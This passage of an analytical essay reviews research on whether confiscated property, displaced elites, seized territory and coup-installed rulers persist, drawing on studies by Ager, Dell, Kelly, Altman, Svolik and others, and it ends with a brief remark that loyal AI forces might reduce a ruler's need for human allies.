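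Investment protected holders less reliably. In the first ten months of 2003 Yukos spent more on exploration and production than any other Russian oil company, and its success made it more valuable to whoever took it. A new building on a claimed plot in East Berlin, by contrast, could permanently prevent the former owner from recovering the land, because the law provided for this and the claimant had to obey it.

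Compensation generally moved the cost of a seizure from the holder to the taxpayer. It helped the French buyers, even though the state was admitting that the émigrés had lost property unfairly, because émigrés who had been paid had less reason to complain. Whether compensation worked depended on who was paying. The émigrés got bonds they could sell, whereas Yukos's shareholders have a judgment against a government that refuses to honour it.

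The contrast case shows that time does not settle who keeps confiscated property, despite the impression left by the famous cases. English buyers had held their land for no more than eighteen years when Rome gave up its claim, while the East German state had held some of the property it lost for about forty. The oldest seizures in East Germany were left in place, but the official reason was Soviet pressure, not their age. Russia's 2026 law protects owners from the 1990s against some claims but exempts religious property, so a church may still ask for a building that the Bolsheviks took a century ago.

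Restitution in these two formerly communist countries cannot show how to recover property from a holder who is still powerful. The communist governments had fallen before anyone drafted a restitution law, and most of the returned property came from states that no longer wanted to keep it. Scholars also pick these two countries because they returned so much, just as they pick England because it returned so little. Nobody can estimate from four cases chosen this way how often seized property is returned. In none of the four did a claimant force a powerful holder to return property it had already sold to thousands of others, which is the kind of case that would help most.

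## Statistical studies of elites and institutions that outlast upheaval

Economists can follow thousands of families or districts instead of relying on a few famous cases. They look for an event that hit some and spared similar others, then compare the two groups generations later. Suppose a fire at the port ruined half the faction's families and missed the rest by luck. The gap between the two groups' grandchildren would show how much of the damage had lasted.

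This method measures only the gap between the two groups, so it misses anything that helped or hurt both equally, even if the effect was large. The gap can also persist when nobody has kept control of anything. For example, the faction's grandchildren might be rich lawyers in another city while the government runs the docks.

### Slaveholding families after the American Civil War

Enslaved people made up about half the wealth of the American South before the Civil War, although only 21% of white households owned any. Emancipation wiped out that wealth, and almost no owner received compensation. But most Southerners kept their land, so planters who had invested mainly in land lost much less than equally rich planters who had invested mainly in enslaved people. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, used this difference to study how long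 the loss lasted.

Ager and colleagues identified slaveholders by matching the 1860 census to a separate government list of slave owners. They then looked for the same men in the 1870 census, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940. Each comparison is between men who were in the same percentile of national wealth in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. The table converts their estimates into percentages, relative to equally wealthy owners of one slave.

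| Slaves owned in 1860 | Fathers' wealth, 1870 | Sons' estimated wealth, 1900 | Grandsons' estimated income, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | −8% | +1% | +2% |
| 4–5 | −19% | 0% | +2% |
| 6–8 | −21% | −2% | +2% |
| 9–17 | −33% | −7% | +3% |
| 18 or more | −39% | −12% | −5% |

According to the abstract, the sons had almost entirely recovered and the grandsons had completely converged. This is a fair summary of most of the table, but it is less certain for the descendants of the largest slaveholders. The 95% confidence interval for their grandsons runs from about 16% below the comparison group to 7% above it, so a sizeable deficit could have remained.

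The sons' figures are also indirect, because the 1900 census did not ask about wealth. Ager and colleagues estimated it from each man's occupation and where he lived, using the typical wealth of such men in 1870. A farmer who had lost most of his father's land would therefore get the same estimate as a neighbouring farmer who had kept all of it. Ager and colleagues checked the method on the fathers, and in the 2019 version of the study the estimates showed a pattern of losses similar to the one in the fathers' reported wealth.

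The recovery of the richest families may not need a special explanation. Their sons had a wealth shortfall of 0.130 log points, compared with 0.488 for their fathers, so about 27% of the loss had passed down. The 2019 version cites a range of 27% to 37% for the share of a difference in fathers' wealth that usually persists among sons. On that measure, these sons recovered at about the ordinary rate, or slightly faster, though the comparison is rough because the two generations' wealth is measured differently. Sons of smaller slaveholders recovered faster than usual.

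Ager and colleagues think the families probably passed on social connections. They doubt that skill in running plantations explains the recovery, because sons also recovered in cities and in counties that grew little cotton. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less than their own, and historians describe planter families using such ties to get into textile mills and trade. But the census did not name a wife's father, so Ager and colleagues had to infer his wealth from the typical wealth of men who had daughters with her first name, birthplace and age. Such estimates are weak evidence that a particular father-in-law paid for a particular mill, and in the published abstract they write only that connections "may have aided" recovery.

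The slaveholders permanently lost legal ownership of people, but their families regained their standing among rich white Southerners. The study does not compare these families with the people they had enslaved, who had the strongest claim to the wealth. In the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021), Boustan says that wealth at the 90th percentile was 15 times the median among white Southerners before the war. Including Black Southerners, she says, would raise the ratio to about 300 to 1.

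The region did not recover as its elite did. Among families in the top 5% of national wealth in 1860, Southerners without a typical slaveholding surname had 68% less wealth than their Northern counterparts in 1870. Their sons had 41% less estimated wealth, and their grandsons had 25% less estimated income. A slaveholder's grandson in 1940 might have regained his family's rank in Georgia and still been much poorer than the grandson of an equally rich man from Ohio.

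Historians had argued for decades about whether the planters survived emancipation as a ruling class. C. Vann Woodward thought they had not, and cited a study of 254 Southern industrialists in which about 80% came from families without slaves. But about 79% of white households had owned no slaves, so slaveholding families supplied industrialists roughly in proportion to their numbers. That would be a steep fall for people who had owned most of the region's wealth, but it would not mean they had disappeared from the elite. Jonathan Wiener followed more than 200 rich planters in western Alabama and found that a family was as likely to stay in the local elite during the war decade as in the decade before. The two findings are compatible if most planters who stayed in the elite did so as landlords and merchants.

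### Lost votes and regained power after 1877

Acemoglu and Robinson read the postwar South as an example of their model, in which landowners who lose formal power spend more on informal power to compensate. Reconstruction, the federal programme for rebuilding the defeated states, gave Black men the vote and protected it with troops. Armed white groups terrorised voters and workers, and in 1877 the federal government stopped using its remaining troops to protect Republican governments in the South. Southern states later introduced poll taxes and literacy tests. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

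The law also helped employers control labour. According to Ager and colleagues, planters secured vagrancy laws, bans on enticing workers away from their employers, and crop-lien laws, which put a landlord's claim on a tenant's harvest ahead of other debts. Some of these rules date from 1865 and 1866, when planters still controlled the state governments. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that after 1877 planters used money and violence to win back governments that would enforce such rules.

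The recovery of slaveholding families is consistent with this reading, as Ager and colleagues say, but does not prove it, because the families could have recovered in the same way if planters had never controlled a legislature. The study compares a landowner who had owned one slave with one who had owned eighteen, and vagrancy laws would have helped both. It would therefore miss most of the benefit to landowners as a group, which is what Acemoglu and Robinson are trying to explain.

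Evidence about workers is more useful but mixed. Planters wanted to keep labourers working in supervised gangs, but freed people refused to sign contracts until many landowners let them farm separate plots for a share of the crop. Workers also moved between employers, and even between states, more freely than the laws allowed, and employers had to offer more than they had spent on keeping slaves. This fits the version of the model in which informal power only partly replaces what the elite has lost, rather than the version in which wages are just as likely to be repressed as before.

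There are also rival explanations for the lost votes. Poorer white voters may have wanted disfranchisement for their own reasons, or Northern politicians may have tired of enforcing the law. Acemoglu and Robinson's account predicts the most intimidation and fraud where cheap labour was worth most to landowners and where there were few enough landowners to share the cost. If white voters' hostility was the cause, repression should vary with their attitudes and party loyalties, even in places without plantations. Comparing county records of violence with crops and landholding could help distinguish these two explanations.

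The model can also be tested against how the system ended. Machines took over most cotton picking in the 1950s and 1960s, which gave landowners less reason to pay for control of labour. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought back federal enforcement in the same period. If counties that mechanised early also stopped obstructing Black voters before federal officials arrived, landowners' interest in cheap labour probably explains much of the obstruction. If obstruction continued until the officials came, the model would have to include some other motive.

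### The grandchildren of China's old elite

Unlike American planters, who kept their land, Chinese landlords lost theirs in the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, and collectivisation soon ended private farming. Officials gave families class labels such as "landlord" or "poor peasant", and a bad label could keep children out of good schools and jobs for decades.

In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alesina, Seror and colleagues combined records of China's land reform with census data and modern household surveys to compare the descendants of landlords and rich peasants with those of other families. The revolutions flattened the differences between the two groups among people who grew up under them. However, the grandchildren of the old elite earned 16% more than those of non-elite families and had completed over 11% more years of schooling.

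Control of land cannot explain this gap, because the families no longer had any to hand down. Alesina and colleagues point to kinship ties and to knowledge and values that parents taught at home, such as a belief in hard work. Some of the gap may also reflect which families were left to survey. Many landlords were killed during land reform and others fled abroad, and those who stayed and survived may have been better connected or more adaptable to begin with.

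Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, also found that elite families kept their status under the new dynasty after the Ming collapsed in the seventeenth century, while the regions that suffered the most destruction stayed worse off. Families more exposed to the destruction turned more towards civil service careers, which they entered by examination. Knowledge of the classics is harder to confiscate than land, so families that expect to lose their land have good reason to educate their children.

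Families like these kept an advantage after losing the resource, so their success is poor evidence that confiscation fails. If the government retook the port, the harbour authority would have its docks back even if the faction's grandchildren became prosperous lawyers.

### Forced mining labour in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, under a system called the mita, the Spanish authorities made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men at a time to work in silver and mercury mines. Every community inside a boundary had to send this share, and those outside it were exempt. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) used regression discontinuity to compare present-day districts on either side of the boundary. If everything else changes gradually across the line, a sudden jump in living standards there is probably due to the mita.

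Her basic equation is

c = α + γ·mita + X′β + f(location) + φ + ε

where c is an outcome such as household consumption, and mita is 1 for a district that sent workers and 0 for one that did not. X covers features such as altitude and slope, f(location) allows living standards to change smoothly across the map, φ separates different stretches of the boundary, and ε is whatever is left over. The estimate of interest is γ, the size of the jump.

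Much of the boundary runs along the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude rather than the mita could cause a jump in outcomes. Dell therefore used only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up were about the same on both sides. Tax and population records from just before 1573 show no difference there either. She estimates that the mita lowers household consumption today by around 25% and raises the share of children with stunted growth by around 6 percentage points. She had much more data on height, which came from a census of schoolchildren, and she says the consumption survey had little statistical power to support more flexible versions of the equation.

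Nobody still controls the mines' forced labour, and the Spanish empire is gone, so the damage must have lasted in some other way. Dell traces it to the colonial government's restrictions on large estates in mita districts, where it did not want landowners competing for the mines' workers. People there held land in common. After the mita ended, Peru abolished communal ownership without giving peasants enforceable titles, and outsiders seized much of their land. Outside the mita districts, estate owners had secure titles and enough influence to get roads built. The state broke up those estates in the 1970s, but small farmers still use the roads.

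In this account, one illegitimate arrangement made the next one easier, although different people profited from each. Dell compares peasants on big estates with peasants whom a predatory state left unprotected, so her findings do not show that big estates are good for the poor. She notes that Peru never offered peasants the secure smallholdings that were common in parts of North America.

### Kelly's objection

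Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the event a researcher is studying. A hundred villages in two valleys may be closer to two independent observations than to a hundred. If one valley suffered under an old empire and, by coincidence, is poor now, a standard analysis may produce apparently overwhelming evidence of a link.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) tested how serious this problem was by generating pairs of unrelated random maps, each patchy, as real data are. Researchers usually call a result significant when its t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is beyond about 2. When the patchiness was realistic, a fifth of the pairs gave values beyond 3.8, though the textbook probability of that is 0.0002. A result would have needed a t statistic of about 6 to pass the usual 5% test.

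Kelly then examined 27 studies from leading journals. In most of them, random patches often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. The published evidence that history had an effect in those places was therefore much weaker than it looked, though history may still have had one.

Statistical corrections for spatial correlation exist, but they can be unreliable. Kelly found in *Direct Standard Errors for Regressions with Spatially Autocorrelated Residuals* that the usual corrections often give significance levels that differ by several orders of magnitude, so researchers can hardly tell which to trust. In *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024), Müller and Watson also found that common corrections fail when the correlation is strong enough, and they studied ways of transforming the data first. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly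 (2024) replaced the original paper's approach with a new regression procedure and two tests. One test substitutes spatial noise for the historical variable, and the other uses synthetic outcomes.

Studies that don't depend on broad geographic patterns can answer the criticism better. Ager and colleagues compare families, and their results look similar when they limit the comparison to families in the same county. A valley's poverty can't explain a gap between two families who both live there. Mismatched names and the wealth proxy are still weaknesses, and Kelly's tests would not detect either. The Chinese study also compares families, so its main risk is probably bias from who survived and stayed.

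Dell's study is more open to doubt because whole districts either sent workers or did not. Dell restricts the comparison to one stretch of the boundary and controls for location, which helps but leaves fewer independent places to compare. The Spanish had also chosen districts partly for their distance from the mines. But Dell also links the mita to estates, insecure titles and roads, which makes the result more believable than a correlation alone. The 25% figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

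### Where landowners did lose their land

After the Second World War, three East Asian governments took land from landlords and sold it cheaply to tenants, and the landlords never got it back. Under American occupation, Japan bought all the rented land of absentee owners and let most resident landlords keep only about a hectare of their rented land. Tenanted land fell from about 46% of Japan's farmland to about 10%. South Korea limited holdings to about three hectares. Taiwan first capped rents, then in 1953 made landlords sell most of the land they still rented out.

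The sharpest contrast with the American South is that Japan's reformers took land from landlords, who then no longer needed cheap labour to farm it. Emancipation ended planters' ownership of people but left them the land, and with it a reason to control whoever worked it. Congress had considered giving confiscated estates to freed people, but by 1866 the chance had passed.

The reformers also needed the landlords less than Mary I or Louis XVIII had needed the buyers of confiscated land. American officers in Tokyo owed Japanese landowners nothing, and Taiwan's government had just arrived from the mainland with its own army. South Korea fits this pattern less well, because landowners had considerable influence in its parliament. But North Korea had already given land to its tenants in 1946, and Southern politicians could see the danger of doing nothing.

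Compensation did not give most landlords the means to recover. In Japan and South Korea, inflation destroyed much of its value. Taiwan paid partly in bonds tied to crop prices and partly in shares of state companies. Many small landlords sold their shares cheaply, but the Koo family, former large landowners, went on to run Taiwan Cement. Establishing that the reforms defeated the landlords as families would require following their grandchildren, as Alesina and colleagues did in China. They found that later generations of families that had lost everything still had an advantage.

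Rapid industrial growth makes it harder to credit the reforms alone. As factories spread, farmland became a smaller part of national wealth and less worth fighting to recover. The length of outside supervision does not explain the difference, since American forces occupied Japan for less than seven years and federal troops remained in the South for twelve. When the Americans handed back power in 1952, millions of Japanese farmers owned the land they worked and could vote to keep it. Freed people in 1877 had the vote but mostly no land, and their landlords were often the people trying to take the vote away. Taiwan's new owners had no real national vote, so the reform there seems to have lasted largely because they owned the land and the government had no reason to reverse its own policy.

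## The record of territory seized by states

Landlords in Japan and Taiwan lost their land because a government stronger than they were ordered them to sell. When one state takes land from another, usually no higher authority can order it to give the land back. The victim can fight for the land, look for allies or put up with the loss, and the taker has usually guessed in advance which it will do.

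### Taking without asking

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, uses a robbery to illustrate three ways of taking something. An armed criminal meets a rich man holding his wallet. He can shoot the man and take it, which is brute force, or he can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the owner won't attack him to get it back. This is a fait accompli, a limited gain taken unilaterally in the expectation that the other side will accept it rather than escalate.

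A robber who grabs a wallet doesn't need the owner to believe a threat, and the owner then has to decide whether to start a fight. If people treat possession as a convention for deciding who keeps something, as the merchants at the port did, the convention also favours the robber once he has the wallet.

Betting that the owner won't fight back makes sense only if the gain is small. Suppose an empty island is worth 5 to its owner, who would lose 8 in ships and lives retaking it, even if the attack were certain to succeed. The owner is better off letting it go. But if the owner expects the same neighbour to come back for three more islands, each also worth 5, and thinks a fight now would prevent that, it has 20 at stake and should fight. So the taker needs to convince the owner that it will stop, which gets harder with every island it takes.

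In 2014 Russia sent troops into Crimea and annexed it rather than demanding it under threat of war, betting that neither Ukraine nor NATO would attack to recover it. A speaker in the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* puts Ukraine's loss at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

Most seizures are far smaller, and many are of land that seems to have little value. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land mostly fails to explain them. In their account, military officers often seize territory to be seen doing it, because they want promotion or political office. If that is right, a claimant who offers a fair price for the land may still be refused, because the officer who took it would lose his reputation by giving it back, even if his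 country gained.

### How many seizures, and how many reversals

Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, compared with 13 public threats that led a state to cede territory. (The manuscript version, which stopped in 2015, had 105 and 12.) The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) adds that 82 of the grabs and only two of the successful threats date from 1945 or later.

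That leaves 30 grabs and 11 successful threats before 1945. States therefore grabbed land about 1.1 times a year in both periods, although The National Interest says such faits accomplis are on the rise. Cessions under public threat almost disappeared after 1945.

The comparison does not show that seizing territory works better than making threats. It counts thirteen threats that succeeded but not the threats that failed, so there is no success rate to compare. The count also leaves out private warnings, which a government that quietly gives up an islet has good reason to keep secret.

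Estimates of how often victims retaliate differ. Of the 112 land grabs on Altman's list, 28 were victims immediately retaking their own land. That leaves 84 separate episodes, with the victim hitting back in a third of them. Another dataset records victims trying to reverse the loss immediately in about two-thirds of cases, usually successfully. Altman's lower figure may leave out counterattacks that failed to regain land, since his list is of grabs that took territory.

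Either way, a high success rate among victims who fought back is weak evidence that the others should have done the same, because states tend to attack when they expect to win. Threats seem to succeed much less often than action. A search of existing datasets found ten cases in which someone used threats to make a taker restore the old situation, and only one succeeded. The taker has already acted on the assumption that nobody will fight, so it is inclined to treat a threat as more of the talk it expected.

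These figures do not show how many seizures lasted. The Falkland Islands count as a seizure by Argentina in 1982, though Britain retook them within eleven weeks. Counting the seizures that lasted requires choosing how long after each one to check. With a ten-year cutoff, the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states and Indonesia's occupation of East Timor both count as successes, although the Soviet Union lost the Baltic states after 51 years and Indonesia lost East Timor after 24.

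Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) uses a larger set of 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from the Dartmouth College institute where he was once a fellow. This total includes failed attempts, so it doesn't update the earlier figure of 112, which counts only grabs that took territory. New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* summarises the book as arguing that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. The typical grab may therefore carry little risk for the state that attempts it, even though some grabs lead to war.

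Islands show how safe seizing territory can be. Altman's slides list 36 island seizures since 1918, or 28 excluding repeats. Only the Falklands seizure led to war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim of any of them. Altman advises states with exposed islands to station some soldiers there, even if they are too few to hold the island, because an attacker would then have to kill or capture them and could no longer expect the owner to let the seizure pass. However, landing troops on an island that another state also claims can itself look like a fait accompli.

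### Why old disputes are hard to settle

A state that does not fight over territory seized from it usually keeps its claim. Hassner (2006), in *The Path to Intractability*, argues that territorial disputes tend to become harder to resolve as they age. People come to see the territory as indivisible, become more definite about its boundaries, and find it harder to think of anything they would accept in its place.

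Soviet troops took the southern Kuril Islands from Japan in 1945, and the Soviet government expelled about 17,000 Japanese residents. In 1956 Moscow offered to hand over Shikotan and the Habomai islets, the smallest of the islands, once the two countries had signed a peace treaty. Japan held out for the two large islands as well. Its government came to call the whole group the Northern Territories and in 1981 gave them a national day, which makes it politically awkward to accept only some of them. Russia amended its constitution in 2020 to forbid ceding territory, and the two countries still have no peace treaty.

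Hassner thinks observers can predict early which territorial disputes will harden from how people first see the territory's unity, boundaries and value, and from whether physical obstacles stop the holder from expanding and settling there. He does not think they can predict when a dispute will end, because the causes come from outside the process and are largely a matter of chance.

Old disputes may be harder to settle simply because the easy ones are gone. For example, if 50 easy disputes each have a 20% chance of settlement per year and 50 hard ones each have a 2% chance, 11% of the disputes settle in the first year. After ten years, about 5 easy and 41 hard ones are left, and only about 4% of those settle in the next year, even though no individual dispute has become harder to settle. Distinguishing this effect from Hassner's process requires following the same dispute over time to see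 whether people's views harden. Views on the Kurils seem to have hardened, but that is only one dispute, and American pressure on Japan in 1956 also contributed to the failure of the two-island deal.

Goddard, Pressman and Hassner (2007) continued the argument in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the same journal. Goddard's earlier research emphasises politics more than the passing of time. Leaders justify a claim in terms that please supporters at home, and those terms may leave them no way to admit that the other side also has a claim. On that view, a dispute could become indivisible during a single election campaign, or stay negotiable for a century if leaders made no public case for their claims.

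When a dispute hardens, it protects the holder because the parties cannot agree on terms for a handover, but it also keeps the holder from being accepted. Russia's control of the Kurils is deeply entrenched, yet after eighty years Japan still does not treat it as normal. The people who live on the islands may well feel differently, since most of them were born under Moscow's rule.

### Refusing to recognise a conquest

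Outsiders can also try to stop a conquest from becoming normal by refusing to recognise it as lawful. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any arrangement made in breach of the 1928 treaty renouncing war. The League of Nations adopted the same policy within weeks. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state should recognise the acquisition of territory by force as legal.

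| Territory | Taken by | Recognition | What ended the taker's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria | Japan, 1931 | Refused by the US and most League members | Defeat in war, 1945 |
| Ethiopia | Italy, 1936 | Granted by Britain and France, 1938 | Defeat in war, 1941 |
| Baltic states | Soviet Union, 1940 | Refused by the US and many others | Soviet collapse, 1991 |
| Goa | India, 1961 | Granted by Portugal, the claimant, 1974 | Nothing, still Indian |
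| East Timor | Indonesia, 1975 | Refused by the UN, granted by Australia | Referendum, 1999 |

Whether other states recognised a seizure is a poor guide to how long it lasted. Ethiopia's emperor returned to power three years after Britain had recognised the Italian conquest, while Japan held Manchuria without recognition until it lost a world war. East Timor is the only case in which non-recognition seems likely to have mattered much, and even there the offer of a vote came from Indonesia, which held the territory. When Indonesia's new president made that offer after the dictatorship fell, the UN had the standing to run the vote because it had never treated the territory's status as settled.

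Refusal to recognise conquests is also less common than the official doctrine suggests. The legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich found that most conquests since the Second World War were never condemned by the international bodies that could have condemned them. This does not always mean that other states accepted them, because a veto can block a resolution. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution against India over Goa, and many newly independent states thought Portugal had no right to be there. But if most conquests go uncondemned, a state holding seized territory can reasonably hope that its own conquest will too, and a claimant cannot rely much on a rule that governments apply mainly to their rivals.

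The Baltic states are the best case for non-recognition. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in August 1940. The United States refused to recognise the annexation, and for the next fifty-one years it let diplomats of the three former governments keep their legations open, paid for out of Baltic funds it had frozen. Other countries were less strict. Britain never formally recognised the annexation, but in the 1960s it used gold the Baltic states had deposited in London to settle British claims against Moscow.

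Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in 1991, but other governments' refusal to recognise their annexation can't have been necessary for this. Ukraine, Georgia and the other Soviet republics were also independent by the end of that year, though hardly any government had still been disputing Soviet rule there. Soviet control ended everywhere because the Soviet state collapsed, partly under pressure from independence movements in the republics themselves.

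Other states' refusal to recognise the 1940 annexation changed the terms on which the Baltic states left the Soviet Union. They could say that they were old states resuming their independence, whereas Ukraine had to present itself as a new one. Estonia and Latvia then gave citizenship automatically to people who had been citizens in 1940 and to their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of people who had moved there under Soviet rule, or whose parents had, had to apply for it. Outsiders thus preserved the 1940 baseline for half a century, but much of the burden fell on people who had played no part in the annexation.

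### Crimea since 2014

In March 2014, 100 members of the UN General Assembly voted to treat the annexation of Crimea as invalid, with 11 against and 58 abstaining. Russia kept Crimea and in February 2022 used it as a base for invading southern Ukraine, the kind of shift in power that Powell had in mind. Ukraine's restraint in 2014 may still have been sensible, given the state of its army, but it did not lead to a lasting settlement.

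Russia has meanwhile been changing Crimea's population. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reports that Russia is thought to have moved more than 200,000 of its citizens there since 2014 and expelled ethnic Ukrainians. It also cites Karelia, much of which the Soviet Union took from Finland in the 1940s. Moscow expelled Finns and assimilated those who remained, and ethnic Russians now make up over 80% of the population. When pollsters asked Finns about twenty years ago whether they wanted Karelia back, most were put off by the cost of absorbing poor, Russian-speaking towns.

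Karelia suggests that a state holding seized land can weaken a rival's claim by replacing the people who gave the rival a reason to want the land. Settlement does not always work, though. Ethnic Latvians fell from about three-quarters of Latvia's population before the war to 52% in 1989, and Latvia still left the Soviet Union. Karelia also differs from Ukraine's case because Finland signed its land away by treaty, which Ukraine has not done.

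The Kremlin still acts as if Crimea's status is unsettled. GIS Reports' *War ends and an end to the war in Ukraine* lists recognition of Crimea as Russian among Moscow's unchanged demands, and Moscow would be unlikely to spend bargaining power on recognition it thought worthless. It came closer to getting recognition in November 2025, when a leaked American peace plan proposed that Crimea be treated as Russian in fact, including by the United States. The plan stopped short of calling the annexation lawful. But the United States kept the Baltic legations open, so its acceptance of even de facto Russian control would make it easier for other states to stop objecting.

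### A norm against conquest, or fear of war

The political scientist Mark Zacher argued in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that conquest had declined because states had come to accept that nobody should change borders by force. He found no successful war of territorial expansion since 1976. If he is right, outsiders' disapproval is much more effective than the mixed record of non-recognition suggests, because it prevents most seizures.

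Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, argues that earlier researchers missed most of the small seizures. Attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than anyone had recognised. States increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. A norm against moving borders should have discouraged these seizures too, but apparently it didn't. Altman therefore concludes that states are avoiding war, and that conquest declined because war declined.

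How far conquest has declined depends on what one counts. The Economist, using Altman's data, reports that violent bids for territory fell from about one a year to almost none, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas. It also estimates that conquest changed the rulers of perhaps 1% of the world's people in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940, compared with fewer than 100,000 people in forty recent years. The recent figure excludes Ukraine, a large omission because Crimea alone had about two million people. Even so, conquest now takes far less of what people value most, and counting an empty reef the same as a province obscures this change.

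Altman's steady total is also not adjusted for the number of independent states, which has roughly tripled since the 1930s, so seizures per state have fallen. Zacher's norm could explain part of that fall, but many of the new states may also be too weak to seize territory.

The choice of empty, undefended targets fits either theory. States that fear war and states that fear outrage would both avoid garrisons, because killing soldiers provokes both. A better test would be a populated place that nobody was ready to defend. Crimea came close to that, and the norm did not stop Russia from seizing it, though it probably explains why so many countries with no claim to Crimea imposed sanctions.

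In 2026 the United States threatened to take Greenland from Denmark by force, as Just Security records. *The Greenland Crisis* (2026), an article in a Danish foreign policy yearbook, tries to explain why President Trump retreated from his most extreme demands at Davos that January. He had made the threat publicly, a method that has worked only twice since 1945 by Altman's count. This gave Denmark and its allies time to object and send soldiers, which a fait accompli is meant to prevent.

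## The record of rulers who seized office

A general who seizes power usually has more to fear from the officers who helped him than from any foreign army. He also has to consider what they, or the voters, would do to him if he stepped down. Researchers have built large databases of such rulers, most of whom did not hold office for long.

### How long they last and how they go

*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024), a draft from the University of Essex, uses a standard database to compare how leaders took office with how they left it. Between 1945 and 2015, 158 of the 308 leaders who took office irregularly, for instance by coup or rebellion, also left it irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 who took office under the normal rules. Coups account for 246 of the 374 irregular exits.

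The people who install a ruler may later remove him. In October 2025, after weeks of protests, the army seized power in Madagascar and President Andry Rajoelina fled. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted to the Sahel Region*, the elite unit that turned on him had helped bring him to power in a 2009 coup.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. The autocrats stayed in office for about seven years on average. In military regimes, where other officers can still restrain the ruler, he had a 16% to 20% chance of losing office each year, and the regime itself had a 13% chance of ending. At a steady 13%, half of these regimes would end within five years. Monarchies ended at a rate of about 2% a year, at which half would last at least 34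 years.

Geddes and colleagues calculate that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy. In about half the cases, the same group stayed in power under a new leader, and when the group also lost power, another autocracy usually replaced it. A country can therefore have a long series of insecure rulers and still remain under the control of people who seized it.

Some kinds of seizure leave the new ruler safer than others. *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell, 2018) studied 773 leaders who took over non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. Those who had overthrown the whole regime, by rebellion, mass protest or a coup that changed the system, were three to five times less likely to lose power by force than those who had gained it in a reshuffle among insiders. Sudduth and Bell think this is because every dictator claims to be strong, and defeating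 the old government is one of the few ways to prove it to rivals.

### From needing allies to not needing them

A new ruler has to share power with the allies who put him in office, but no court can make him keep the bargain. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models the threat of a coup as the allies' protection. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while that threat is credible, and "established" once the ruler has gathered enough power to defeat any rebellion by his allies.

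The faction at the port could go from one to the other quite quickly. Suppose its leader starts taking money that belongs to his captains. They would gain 30 from a successful coup and lose 70 from a failed one, so a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 70%. At first the chance is 80%, but the leader moves companies of guards under his personal command one at a time, and each transfer lowers it by 4 percentage points. After the third transfer it is 68%, so a coup is no longer worth attempting and the leader can take what he likes.

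The captains should have struck after the second transfer. But it may have looked like a routine posting, and a coup over a false alarm is just as dangerous as any other. Boix and Svolik (2009) stress that a ruler also knows more than his allies do about what the government takes in, so he can lie about how much there is to share. They argue that both sides have good reason to set up institutions that reduce the resulting suspicion. If the captains sat on a council that saw the accounts and approved every posting, they would be less likely to miss a real power grab or to revolt over an imaginary one. A dictator's council or party can therefore make his regime last longer, even if it limits what he can take.

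Chile's junta followed something like this path. After the 1973 coup, its members planned to take turns as president, but Augusto Pinochet consolidated control and stayed until 1990. Svolik's account would also explain why dictators' time in office varies so much. Many fall to their allies early, and the few who get past that stage can stay for decades.

Selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, concerns how many supporters a ruler has to keep satisfied. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs. A ruler who needs only a few people can pay each of them well with money taken from everybody else. He can pay them less if they are easy to replace.

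Suppose a ruler needs ten officers and has 100 a year to spend on them, enough to pay each 10. A rival promises the same 10 to anyone who helps him, but once in power he can choose any ten officers he wants. If there are 20 candidates, an officer who switches sides has a 50% chance of keeping a place, so switching is worth 5 a year on average. If there are 1,000, the chance is 1% and switching is worth 0.1. The ruler can then keep nearly all the money, and his officers will still be afraid to leave him.

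Geddes and colleagues agree that these supporters matter, but they object that the theory cannot explain why regimes change, since it treats the size of both groups as fixed. They also think it matters who the supporters are. Ten generals who command their own troops can restrain a ruler in a way that ten of his cousins can't. Zhu adds that outsiders can hardly ever count either group in a real autocracy. Svolik's version seems more useful for following a single ruler over time, because researchers can at least observe purges and changes of command. In both accounts, a ruler needs other people to fight for him, but loyal AI forces might change that.

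### Whether time itself protects a ruler

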